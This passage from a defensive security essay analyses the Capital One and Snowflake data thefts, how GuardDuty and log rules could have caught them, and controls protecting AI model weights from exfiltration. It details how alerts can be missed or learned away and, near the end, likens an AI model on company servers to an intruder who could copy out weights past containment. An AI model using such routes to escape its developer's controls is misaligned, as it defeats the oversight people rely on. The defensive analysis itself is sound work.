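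The choice is different for service accounts, the logins that programs use, because a program that loads sales figures overnight can't approve a prompt on a phone. It usually logs in with a stored key or token, and anyone who copies that secret can log in too. But the program tends to run on the same few servers, so its allowlist can be very short and rarely needs to change. Attaching this list to the program's own user instead of the whole Snowflake account keeps it separate from the more complicated list for staff.

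After the Anodot theft, RH-ISAC advised companies to enable multi-factor authentication on all Snowflake accounts, particularly those that outside services can reach. Multi-factor authentication protects people who log in with passwords, but it would not have stopped a thief who already held a valid token. RH-ISAC's advice to replace the tokens and check the logs for unfamiliar addresses was more useful for that theft.

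### The settings in April 2024 and now

The victims could have set up the most important controls before the thefts, which Mandiant traced to April 2024. On April 4 of that year, phData (2024), a consultancy that works with Snowflake's customers, advised applying a strict network policy to every account, using multi-factor authentication, and blocking exports to addresses typed into a command. The block on exports to internal stages existed before the change in early 2025, but Snowflake's notice doesn't give the block's launch date.

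None of these controls was on by default. In June 2024, CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks* cited a report that Snowflake was only then planning to make multi-factor authentication the default.

Snowflake has since required multi-factor authentication for all human users, with a deadline of November 2025 according to AlgeriaTech's *One Breach, Dozens of Victims*. Network policies and export restrictions still protect only customers who turn them on.

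## Detecting the theft while it is under way

A network rule can't stop a thief whose requests come from an allowed network, and in 2019 no rule at Capital One blocked Thompson's requests. The bank could then have limited the theft only by noticing her activity in its logs and cutting off her access before she had copied much.

### What GuardDuty reads

GuardDuty is AWS's paid service for spotting suspicious activity. It doesn't block requests. It reads a customer's logs and creates alerts, called findings, each with a severity from low to high. According to AWS, its basic sources are:

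- CloudTrail's management events, which record requests that set up, change or list a customer's resources.
- VPC flow logs, which record the addresses a company's servers exchange traffic with and how much they send.
- DNS query logs, which record the internet names those servers look up.

None of these shows anyone reading a file in a bucket. AWS's *Monitoring data security with managed Amazon security services* classifies listing an account's buckets as a management event, and listing or reading the files in a bucket as a data event. Request 2 therefore produced a management event, and request 3 produced data events.

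AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty expands threat detection coverage* (2020) announced that GuardDuty began to read S3 data events on July 31, 2020. Thompson had copied the bank's files 16 months earlier. GuardDuty gets the events directly from S3, so customers don't have to turn on data event logging in CloudTrail. New customers got this feature, S3 Protection, by default, but existing customers had to enable it. A company that adopted GuardDuty before the feature launched may still have no monitoring of file reads and not realize it.

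GuardDuty creates a finding when a caller's address is on a list of known bad addresses or Tor exit points, or when activity meets a fixed condition, such as someone using a server's credentials outside AWS. For less clear-cut cases, it uses a machine learning model of each caller's normal behavior. According to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types*, the model tracks who made the request, from where, for which action and bucket, and how many requests there were.

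### Findings for requests 2 and 3

The GuardDuty finding that best fits Thompson's theft is triggered when credentials that AWS issued to a server are used from a machine outside AWS. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* rates it as high severity. This detection was available before the Capital One theft; AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Enhances Detection of EC2 Instance Credential Exfiltration* dates it to GuardDuty's launch in November 2017. If the bank had turned GuardDuty on, and Thompson used the credentials from her own connection (reading A), her first listing command on March 22, 2019, should have produced this finding.

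The same command should also have triggered a medium-severity finding for listing resources from a Tor exit point. AWS's *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty* does not list this finding among those added after March 2019, so it almost certainly existed by then. The listing on April 21 came from an IPredator address, so it would not have triggered the finding.

| Finding | Log it needs | Available in March 2019? | Reading A | Reading B |
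|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server credentials used outside AWS | Management events for request 2, S3 data events for request 3 | For request 2 only | Flags both requests | No finding |
| Resources listed from Tor | Management events | Almost certainly | Flags request 2 on March 22 | No finding |
| Files requested from Tor | S3 data events | No, July 2020 at the earliest | Flags any copying through Tor, but not through IPredator | No finding |
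| Unusual file reads | S3 data events | No, July 2020 at the earliest | Probably flags request 3 | May flag request 3 |
| Server credentials used from another AWS account | Management events or S3 data events | No, January 2022 | Doesn't apply, because her addresses were outside AWS | No finding |

The finding for unusual file reads is the only one in the table that might have detected the theft under reading B, in which the bank's own server relays the requests. The source address would look normal, but the finding's machine learning model also takes into account the action, the bucket and the number of requests. AWS gives the example of a role that suddenly uses S3 for the first time. The WAF-Role had probably never read many of the files that Thompson copied. In July 2022, AWS replaced the first version of this finding with the current one, which uses the model.

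Until AWS added the finding in the last row in January 2022, a thief could avoid the alert for use outside AWS by using the stolen credentials on a server rented from AWS. In its announcement, AWS demonstrated the finding by copying credentials from one server to another in an unrelated account and using them to list a private bucket. A high-severity alert appeared "shortly after". The severity is only medium if GuardDuty's administrator also monitors the other account, because companies often have innocent reasons for such traffic.

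AWS has since extended both findings to credentials issued to Lambda functions and to containers, most recently in September 2026. The findings still don't cover roles that an outside vendor takes on, like those in the Qubole theft. For these roles, GuardDuty can use only lists of bad addresses or its model of normal behavior.

In March 2026, AWS added a finding that warns a customer when someone uses an access key that Amazon's threat intelligence has identified, from patterns of use, as potentially compromised. The finding draws on information that no single customer has, and only AWS could have compared Thompson's requests across all her victims. AWS doesn't explain which patterns it looks for, so it is hard to judge whether the finding would have covered her requests.

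Capital One could also have written its own alert without GuardDuty. Because the WAF-Role didn't normally list buckets, a simple rule would have been enough:

flag = (role is the WAF-Role) AND (action is listing buckets)

This would have flagged request 2 under both readings, because it does not depend on the source address. It is hard to know beforehand which of a company's many roles never list buckets, but a program can identify them from a few months of logs and then watch for exceptions.

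### Why GuardDuty did not catch the theft

Chris Farris, a cloud security specialist, asked why GuardDuty had not caught Thompson. Neither the criminal charges nor the bank regulator's findings mention the service, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence.

In 2019, GuardDuty could not have detected the copying itself. Shortly after Thompson's arrest, Amazon gave Krebs on Security a statement listing services customers could use against such threats. Krebs wrote that GuardDuty was meant to raise alarms about scanning for vulnerable systems and about unusually large data transfers to or from unexpected places. But at the time, GuardDuty could measure data transfers only from the flow logs of servers in a VPC. Under reading A, the files went from S3 to Thompson's computer without passing through any of the bank's servers, so those logs would not have recorded the transfer.

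This doesn't explain why there was no alert about request 2. There are four possible reasons.

**The bank may not have turned GuardDuty on.** That would fully explain the lack of alerts, but there is no direct evidence for it. GuardDuty is optional, and Krebs described the services on Amazon's list as mostly "a la carte". Amazon's statement recommended GuardDuty without saying whether Capital One used it, and the bank declined to comment on the record.

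GuardDuty was probably available wherever the bank needed it, but customers enable it separately in each of AWS's geographical regions, so the bank could have left it off in some. Martini places the bank's servers in US states other than Washington, and AWS's history of GuardDuty shows no ordinary US region joining after the launch. Stockholm had no coverage until May 9, 2019, but Thompson's use of a Swedish VPN is irrelevant because coverage depends on the region where AWS logs the request, not on the caller's location.

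**GuardDuty raised an alert and nobody acted on it.** This is the only explanation with any official support, though the support is general.

Under reading B, the requests came from the bank's own server, so AWS's request logs would have shown the bank's addresses and neither of the findings available for request 2 would have applied. But the server would have had to relay nearly 30 gigabytes, which GuardDuty might have detected in the flow logs. Until October 2020, GuardDuty also had a finding for connections from Tor to a company's servers, UnauthorizedAccess:EC2/TorIPCaller. On a server that handles public web traffic, this finding would have been weak evidence of an attack, since some ordinary visitors use Tor too.

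Reading B is less likely than reading A, and the region explanation is weak. The most plausible explanations are therefore that the bank hadn't turned GuardDuty on, at least where it mattered, or that nobody followed up an alert. The public evidence is not enough to tell which.

Capital One hired William Bengtson, who had published Netflix's method for detecting stolen server credentials, after Thompson had copied the data. Krebs reported that he became the bank's director of cloud security about two months before her arrest.

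### What the bank regulator found

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. According to OCC (2020), the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving important systems to the cloud and had then been slow to correct the weaknesses. The OCC gave the bank some credit for notifying customers and dealing with the consequences.

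OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) finds that, from around 2015, the bank failed to establish appropriate risk management for its cloud systems, including the design of certain network security controls, adequate controls to prevent data loss, and "effective dispositioning of alerts". Dispositioning an alert means investigating it and deciding what to do about it. The bank was therefore receiving alerts of some kind but, in the regulator's view, not handling them properly.

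The finding makes an ignored alert more plausible but doesn't show that one existed. The order doesn't identify which software produced the alerts or connect any of them with Thompson. Capital One agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

According to the order, internal auditors also missed numerous weaknesses and did not report effectively on those they found. When they did raise concerns, the board failed to take effective action to hold managers accountable. A better detection tool would not have solved this problem, because someone still needs the time and authority to act on what it finds.

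Among other changes, the order required Capital One to develop ways "to prevent and detect unauthorized disclosure of sensitive information" from its systems. American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach* reports that the regulator has since lifted the order.

### Activity that GuardDuty learns to expect

Since September 7, 2021, GuardDuty has learned where a company normally uses its servers' credentials. If one outside machine keeps using a server's credentials, GuardDuty comes to treat that use as expected and stops reporting it. It still reports use from new machines, and it reassesses the old ones as behavior changes.

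AWS added this learning feature to reduce false alarms. Some companies route their cloud servers' internet traffic through their own data centers, so legitimate requests appear to come from outside AWS. Without the feature, such a company would get the same false alert every day, and its staff would soon ignore it.

If no one stops a thief after the first alerts, the model may come to treat the thief's machine as normal and stop issuing new ones. AWS doesn't say how much activity this takes, so a defender can't know how long the alerts will last. This learning can't have caused the lack of alerts in 2019, because AWS introduced it more than two years after the theft.

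Thompson might have kept triggering findings even under the present system, because she changed addresses. Martini lists three different IPredator addresses, for March 12, March 22 and April 21, as well as the Tor exit points. A patient thief copying small amounts every day from one rented server would be more likely to benefit from the system's learning.

AWS also lets customers write suppression rules to hide findings they don't need. For traffic that leaves through a data center, AWS recommends a rule with two conditions: the type of finding and the data center's address. If an administrator leaves out the address, the rule hides every finding of that type, including those caused by a thief.

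The safest approach is to treat the first finding about a server's credentials as an emergency and suppress it only after someone has identified the outside machine.

### Copying time and response time

An alert reduces the loss only if someone acts on it before the copying ends. The time available depends on the amount of data and the speed of the connection:

copying time = size × 8 ÷ speed

The 8 is there because people measure files in bytes and connections in bits, and a byte is eight bits. For Capital One's 30 gigabytes and a connection of 100 megabits (0.1 gigabits) per second:

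30 × 8 ÷ 0.1 = 2,400 seconds = 40 minutes

On the defender's side, the delay has two parts: the time from the suspicious request to the alert, and the time from the alert until someone cuts the thief off. The defender may also get a head start if the alert comes from a request made before the copying began. An alert can save some of the data only if:

alert delay + response time < head start + copying time

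To save all of it, the alert delay and the response time together must be no longer than the head start.

The table assumes that the first file read triggers the alert, so the thief has no head start, and that the alert takes 15 minutes to arrive. The "program" column allows one more minute for software to cut the thief off, and the "analyst" column allows an hour for a person on duty. These times are illustrative. The last column uses Capital One's response time of two days. The bank received the outsider's tip on July 17, 2019, and determined on July 19 that there had been an intrusion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige Thompson*.

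| Thief's speed | Time to copy 30 gigabytes | Taken before a program reacts (16 minutes) | Taken before an analyst reacts (75 minutes) | Taken in two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 minutes | All | All | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 40 minutes | 12 gigabytes (40%) | All | All |
| 10 megabits per second | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1.2 gigabytes (4%) | 5.6 gigabytes (19%) | All |
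| 1 megabit per second | 2 days 19 hours | 0.1 gigabytes (0.4%) | 0.6 gigabytes (2%) | 21.6 gigabytes (72%) |

At 100 megabits per second or more, an analyst who takes an hour to respond is too late to prevent the loss. Losing even a small percentage of the data can be serious. If the records of the 106 million Capital One victims were spread evenly through the files, the 4% in the third row would cover about four million people.

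The two-day figure is a harsh comparison for the bank, because the tip arrived long after the copying, when there was less reason to hurry. But the tip also included the address of a file containing the thief's commands, far more information than most alerts provide.

An alert about request 2 would have been more valuable than one about request 3 because it would have given an analyst more time to respond. Thompson listed the buckets and copied files on the same day, but Martini doesn't give the times. If she took two hours to look through the list, an analyst who responded in 75 minutes would have prevented the whole theft. If she started copying after five minutes, at 100 megabits per second, the same analyst would have been too late.

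The bank may have had an earlier chance to detect the theft. On March 12, ten days before the main copying, someone at an IPredator address tried to access the bank's data. If that attempt used the stolen credentials to make a management request, GuardDuty could have raised an alert then. If it only reached the firewall server, GuardDuty would not have reported stolen credentials. Martini doesn't say which happened.

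Repeated activity can take longer to reach the analyst. GuardDuty groups later occurrences with the existing finding and, by default, sends notifications about them only every six hours. Since October 2018, customers have been able to shorten this to one hour or 15 minutes. If an analyst dismisses the first notification about a role as a harmless test, the next one could arrive, under the default setting, long after a thief has finished copying 30 gigabytes.

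The same response times are more useful against larger thefts. Security Magazine's *Hacker Responsible for Capital One Data Breach Hacked More Than 30 Companies* (2019) reports that the amounts taken from Thompson's other victims varied widely, but dividing the prosecutors' total of 20 terabytes by 30 companies gives an average of about 670 gigabytes. Copying that much at 100 megabits per second would take nearly 15 hours, so an analyst who reacted in 75 minutes would have saved more than 90% of it.

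### Cutting off a thief who already has the credentials

A company that detects a theft also has to choose a response that stops it. As one option, AWS suggests terminating the compromised server or shutting down the application, which keeps the thief from fetching new credentials when the old ones expire. But the credentials already on the thief's computer can remain valid for up to six hours. In that time, a thief with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could copy 270 gigabytes, nine times the amount taken from Capital One.

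To stop the copying sooner, the company has to attach a deny policy to the role itself. AWS checks the role's policies at every request, so the denial also applies to credentials AWS has already issued. A program can attach the policy automatically whenever GuardDuty produces a high-severity finding about a server's credentials.

A false alarm, however, cuts off the legitimate server too. That would have been a reasonable risk for Capital One's firewall server, at least for access to customer data. For a server that processes loans, the bank might prefer to call an analyst first and accept that some data could be stolen in the meantime. As a compromise, the program could block the role from reading files but leave its other permissions in place.

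### Snowflake's login and query logs

GuardDuty could not have alerted Snowflake's customers to the theft, even if they used it for their own AWS accounts. A customer's GuardDuty reads the logs of that customer's accounts, but Snowflake keeps the tables in its own accounts. Request 4 was a login to Snowflake's software, not a request to AWS's permission system, so it didn't produce a CloudTrail event in the customer's account either. Customers had to look for signs of the theft in Snowflake's own logs.

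Two of these logs cover the theft. The login history records each login attempt, with the time, user, address, type of proof used (such as a password) and whether it succeeded. Request 4 would appear there. The query history records the commands that each session ran, which would include requests 5 and 6.

Customers can read both logs in two ways. According to Snowflake's documentation, the Account Usage views cover the past year but can lag by up to two hours for logins and 45 minutes for queries. Functions in Snowflake's Information Schema return the same kinds of events without this delay, but only for the past seven days.

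The delay matters because Snowflake thefts can also be quick. Vimeo's 106 gigabytes, for example, would take about two hours and 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. A company that checked only the year-long login view might not find the thief's login until the download was nearly complete.

A simple rule would have flagged the method the group used in 2024:

flag = (user has not logged in from this address in the past 90 days) AND (session exports data to a stage OR downloads files from one)

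A program can take the old addresses from the year-long view, where the delay doesn't matter, and use the faster functions to check new logins and commands every few minutes. The real users had probably never logged in from the group's addresses, so the first condition would normally have been true after request 4. The second would have become true at request 5, before the files left Snowflake.

The company could also send a low-priority alert for a login from a new place alone. This would give the earliest warning, but employees who travel or work from home would often trigger it. A login followed by an export is much stronger evidence of theft, since few people log in from a new place and immediately export large tables.

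Requests 5 and 6 may be only minutes apart, so a program should respond before a person does. It could activate a strict network policy for that user, which would also cut off the open session. If the alert is false, the employee is locked out until an administrator removes the policy, but everyone else can keep working.

The rule misses a thief who runs SELECT queries and saves the rows, because this doesn't use a stage. The program therefore also needs to raise an alert when a user at a new address reads more than a set number of rows. A thief who works through a contractor's infected laptop may connect from an address the user has often used before. The only sign is then unusual activity, such as an export far larger than any the user has made before.

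Service accounts are easier to monitor than people because they run nearly the same commands from the same few addresses each time, so almost any change deserves an alert. After a theft of vendors' tokens like the one in April 2026, a customer could look for vendor logins from unusual addresses. If the thief worked from inside the vendor's systems, as ShinyHunters' claims suggest is possible, the addresses would match the usual ones, and the customer would have to look for queries to tables that the vendor's tool had never read before.

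## Protecting buckets that hold frontier model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers its developer sets by training it, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that rents computers from AWS can keep the weights as files in an S3 bucket, under the same permission system that allowed Thompson's requests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the AI company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. It explains that a thief could run a stolen copy on their own machines, without the company's monitoring or filters for dangerous requests.

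### How weights differ from customer records

A weights bucket is easier to guard than Capital One's storage because few roles need to read it. There are perhaps three or four, mainly the one used by the inference servers, which run the model to answer users. An administrator can list those roles and their networks by hand, and access by almost anything else is suspicious.

A thief also needs nearly all of a model's weights to run it, whereas 4% of Capital One's records could have exposed about four million people. An alert that arrives halfway through the copying can therefore still keep the thief from getting a usable model. The remaining weights are still at risk afterwards, because the thief can keep the first half and come back for the rest. Resuming the copy is easy, since the sync command that Thompson used skips files the caller already has, and S3 lets a caller request just part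 of a large file.

Other differences make model weights harder to protect. The WAF-Role had no obvious need to read credit card applications, so Capital One could probably have removed that permission. But an inference server has to load the whole model, so its role needs permission to read every weight file. Developers also run models in several regions and often on several companies' clouds, and each copy of the weights needs its own protection.

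Once a server has loaded the weights, a thief who controls the server can copy them from its memory without sending a request to S3. The bucket's policies therefore can't block the theft, and its logs won't record it.

### The two thefts against a weights bucket

Suppose S3 accepts reads of the weights only from the VPC that contains the inference servers, and no other VPC shares its endpoint. The table applies the methods used in the 2019 Capital One theft and the 2024 Snowflake thefts, along with some variations, to this setup.

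| Thief's method | Result |
|---|---|
| Copies a server's credentials and uses them through Tor or a VPN (Capital One, reading A) | Refused |
| Relays requests through a public-facing server in another VPC (reading B) | Refused |
| Relays requests through an inference server (reading B) | Allowed |
| Uses an employee's stolen password from a rented server (Snowflake, 2024) | Refused |
| Uses an employee's stolen password from a machine in the inference VPC | Allowed, if the employee may read the weights |

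Anthropic also guards against stolen passwords with what it calls two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A stolen password alone would not give access to the weights. A thief would have to take over an employee's session during an approved period or deceive the second person.

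Requiring approval to read the weights doesn't help against a thief who controls an inference server. These servers start at all hours as demand changes, so their role must be able to read the weights without approval. The thief's remaining obstacle is getting the weights out of the network.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Anthropic's 2025 report describes "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. Most of the report's other new controls follow established practice, but Anthropic called this one more unusual and experimental. A model's weights are far larger than its answers, so a limit that customers hardly notice can make copying the weights very slow.

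The table uses the copying-time formula from the discussion of detection. The last column assumes, as before, that an analyst cuts the thief off 75 minutes after the copying starts.

| Speed limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 5 terabytes | Share of 1 terabyte taken in 75 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes | All |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours | 56% |
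| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.6 days | 5.6% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 46 days | 0.6% |

If a thief copies data at 100 megabits per second, an analyst who would have been too late to save Capital One's files would stop the theft of 1 terabyte of weights before 6% had been copied. Copying the weights could take less time than this assumes, because a thief may be able to compress them first, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns.

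In May 2025 Anthropic had not yet lowered its limits on outbound data to the speeds it wanted. It expected the limits to become low enough, over time, that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to copy the weights before being noticed. It said that setting limits had already helped by forcing it to find out how data left its systems. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

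Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls as remaining work. Exceptions matter a great deal for a speed limit, because a thief could get around it through a single backup job that is allowed to send data at full speed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July version of its rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the 2025 protections. Neither document gives the actual limit, since knowing it would help a thief plan.

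### Routes that avoid the limit

A developer enforces an egress limit at the gateway, where traffic leaves the cluster of servers for the internet. A thief who reads the bucket through its public address, as Thompson did under reading A, bypasses that gateway. S3 sends the files straight to the thief as fast as the thief's connection allows, even if the cluster's limit is 10 megabits per second.

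The network rule on the bucket blocks this route, but it doesn't stop a thief who reads the weights from an inference server and sends them out through the gateway. The developer therefore needs both the rule and the limit, because the rule forces the thief to work from inside the cluster, where the limit applies.

A thief on an inference server could also upload the weights to an outside bucket through the VPC endpoint. This traffic doesn't cross the internet gateway, and the developer can't slow it down much without delaying every server that loads the model. S3 can also copy a file directly from one bucket to another without the data passing through the server. The developer therefore also needs the endpoint policies and SCPs that refuse requests to outside buckets.

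| Route out | Network rule on the bucket | Egress limit at the gateway | Policies against outside buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from the bucket's public address | Refuses | No effect | No effect |
| Copy to the thief's bucket through the endpoint | No effect | No effect | Refuse |
| Send from an inference server through the gateway | No effect | Slows | No effect |

### Customer traffic sets a floor

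A developer can't limit outgoing data to less than it has to send its customers. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model's weights are about the same size. On those figures, the limit must be at least about 93 megabits per second, and a thief who used all of that bandwidth could copy the weights in about a day.

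One reply is to compress the model's answers before they leave the cluster and restore them outside. Ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so the same answers fit through a tighter limit. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made this proposal earlier, and put the chance that it would be a useful line of defense, even without strong guarantees, at about 60%. The time it buys is easy to work out:

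days to copy = size of weights ÷ (daily output × compressed share)

The simplest compression method that Rinberg and colleagues tested uses a small language model to predict each word of the text from the words before it. Words the model predicts well take very little space to record, and an identical model outside the cluster can recover the text exactly. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its original size, which stretches one day to about five. Small add-ons trained on particular subjects reduced it to 9%, or about ten days.

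They also asked the model to shorten its own answers before compressing them. This achieved a compression ratio of about 3% on mathematics and programming problems, and they estimated the gain at about 20 days. In a more extreme version, a weaker model outside the cluster drafts the answer and receives only ten yes-or-no replies from the stronger one. In theory, this could delay a thief for 250 days, but on the harder tests it fixed only 7% to 38% of the problems that the weaker model had got wrong. They don't consider this version ready for use.

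All these results depend on two uncertain numbers, the amount of text a data center sends out each day and the size of the model's weights. A commenter on the post estimated each at 1 to 10 terabytes, noting that Anthropic had written of "multi-terabyte" weights in February 2026. Without compression, copying the weights would then take between 2.4 hours and 10 days. A service that also returns images or video needs a higher limit, and compressing text won't shrink the images or video.

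Another commenter objected that a thief who used the entire limit for a day would cut off every customer, and someone would notice. To avoid notice, a thief can use only the capacity that customers leave unused. If the developer sets the limit at 1.5 times normal traffic to cope with busy hours, that spare capacity is half a terabyte a day, and copying the weights takes two days. A thief who has broken into several data centers can copy them faster by taking a different part from each. The developer can allow for busy hours more safely by permitting short bursts but capping the total for the day.

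The floor is therefore less of a problem, at least where someone is watching, because even one day is long compared with a 75-minute response. Compression is most useful against a thief nobody has noticed, because it gives the developer more days to find the break-in.

### An example bucket

A developer could start with the following policy for a bucket of weights:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
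  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadOnlyFromInferenceNetwork",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::model-weights/*",
      "Condition": {"StringNotEquals":
        {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0f1e2d3c"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ReadOnlyByInferenceRole",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
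      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::model-weights/*",
      "Condition": {"ArnNotEquals":
        {"aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/inference"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ChangeRulesOnlyAfterReview",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:PutBucketPolicy", "s3:DeleteBucketPolicy",
                 "s3:PutReplicationConfiguration"],
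      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::model-weights",
      "Condition": {"ArnNotEquals":
        {"aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/policy-release"}}
    }
  ]
}
```

Unlike the bank's rule, this policy keeps its tests in separate deny statements, because a reader has to pass both. Adding the encryption key, the conditions for a read are:

read succeeds = (request comes from the inference VPC) AND (caller has the inference role) AND (caller may use the key)

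The policy makes no exception for AWS's own services, so a thief can't use Athena or another service to read the files. Blocking these services would be impractical for a bank's analysts, but inference servers don't need them to load a model.

S3 can encrypt the weight files with a key from AWS's key management service. A reader then also needs permission to use the key, even if the bucket's policy allows the read. In the key's own policy, the developer should let only the inference role and the training job that writes the files use the key. The developer should also put different people in charge of the key and the bucket, so that someone who opens up access to the bucket, by mistake or on purpose, doesn't also expose the weights.

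The last statement lets only the policy-release role change the bucket's policy or set up automatic copying to another bucket. No person should be able to take on this role directly. Instead, a release program uses the role to apply changes that two people have approved. Anthropic describes similar rules for changes to its security code, including extra reviews, cryptographic signatures and a designated team for critical files.

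The developer should repeat this statement in an SCP, because AWS lets the root user of the bucket's account edit a bucket policy even when the policy forbids it. The same approval process also has to cover the key's policy, the endpoint policy and the inference role. Otherwise an administrator could give another server the inference role without changing the bucket policy.

**Alerts.** CloudTrail should record every read of these files, which costs little for a bucket with so few readers. A useful rule would be:

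flag = (request is for a weights file) AND (caller has never read one before OR server has already loaded the model)

The rule should also cover refused requests, since the policy will refuse most new readers. If a server reads the files repeatedly without restarting, someone may be using it to copy them. The developer could add a decoy file with a tempting name that no server needs, so that any attempt to read it calls for an immediate response. Anthropic lists such decoys among its monitoring measures but doesn't say where it puts them.

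The first failure to plan for is an outage. If an administrator replaces the VPC and forgets to update the policy, running servers keep working because the weights are already in memory, but new servers can't load the model. The developer should first test each change on a bucket that holds a harmless model.

### The same design on Google Cloud and Azure

A developer that serves its model from other clouds has to rebuild these controls with each provider's own tools.

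| Purpose | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse reads from unexpected networks | Bucket policy or RCP | VPC Service Controls, bucket IP filtering | Storage firewall, network security perimeter |
| Private route to storage | VPC endpoint | Private Google Access, Private Service Connect | Private endpoint |
| Separate control of keys | Key Management Service | Cloud KMS | Key Vault |
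| Log of file reads | CloudTrail data events | Data Access audit logs | Storage resource logs |

Cloud providers' tools for restricting access don't match exactly. Google's VPC Service Controls, for example, put a boundary around whole projects and can also block copying to projects outside it. Doing the same on AWS takes several policies. A team that knows one provider's rules well can easily leave a gap in another's, and that gap could let a thief take the weights even if the copies stored elsewhere are protected.

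### Insiders at the cloud provider

Amazon's software evaluates every policy in the example, and Amazon's staff maintain the machines it runs on. A bucket policy can't stop someone who can change how S3 applies policies, or who can access the memory of a server running the model. Amazon has controls over its staff, but its customers can't enforce them.

Critics have raised this objection against Anthropic, which runs its models on the clouds of companies that also develop AI. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic promises a high level of protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. The critics argued that Anthropic was promising more than it could deliver, because an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give such a team access to the machines that run Claude.

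Anthropic employees replied that the standard doesn't cover this case because it excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. In their view, that includes people at a cloud provider. They added that Anthropic applies the same protections in its partners' clouds as elsewhere, and that few people at the partners have authorized access to the weights. The critics answered that someone who can reach the machine doesn't need authorization.

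The wording supports the critics on the narrow question of what Anthropic promised. The standard ties its definition of insiders to the phrase "internal employees". According to Anthropic's policy, the company widened this exclusion on May 14, 2025. Before then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. One reason it gave for the change was that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be able to steal a model, which seems to refer to its own staff.

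Anthropic has the better case on whether a cloud company would actually steal a customer's model weights. The main critic agreed that such a theft was unlikely. A cloud company caught stealing from a customer would face criminal charges and could lose many of its other customers. But the incentive to steal grows with the value of the weights, and a dishonest technician has less to lose than the company.

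One way a developer can rely less on the provider's honesty is by contract. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, penetration testing, approval for access to deployed models and protections against insiders.

The second is technical. The Decoder describes an OpenAI proposal to keep weights encrypted until they are loaded onto a GPU, the type of chip that runs the model, and to let only authorized GPUs decrypt them. A technician who copied a disk or the server's ordinary memory would then get only encrypted data. This goes further than the key in the example bucket, where S3 decrypts the files before sending them to the server. The developer would still have to trust the GPU's maker and whoever authorizes the GPUs.

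None of this makes the bucket rules less worthwhile against outsiders like Thompson and the Snowflake group.

### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights at five security levels, based on the strongest attackers a developer could probably keep out. The last column gives a rough estimate of how much protection the controls in this section would provide.

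| Level | Attackers | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The network rule should be enough |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | The network rule stops the methods used in 2019 and 2024 |
| 3 | Organized criminals and insiders | Also needs separate keys, two-person approval and egress limits |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations | Slows an attacker, but isn't enough alone |
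| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations | Small part of what is needed |

Thompson fits level 2, since she took whatever her scan turned up. The Snowflake group was better organized, but it also relied on an easy opportunity. Resisting both thefts would therefore be only weak evidence that a developer could protect its weights from a state. A state's hackers can use flaws that nobody else knows about, bribe staff or tamper with hardware, and the network rule works only if the machines inside the permitted network are trustworthy.

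Anthropic's 2025 standard is around level 3. It covers organized cybercrime groups and basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically target the company. The undated essay *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most AI companies at levels 2 to 3 and estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" (security level 4) for models that could replace the rare experts now needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. But the policy presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, the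 developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behavior by insiders, whether they are people or its own AI systems.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

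An AI model that runs on a company's servers and can write code is in much the same position as a thief who has broken into one of them. OpenAI published a good deal about this problem in 2026, after a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

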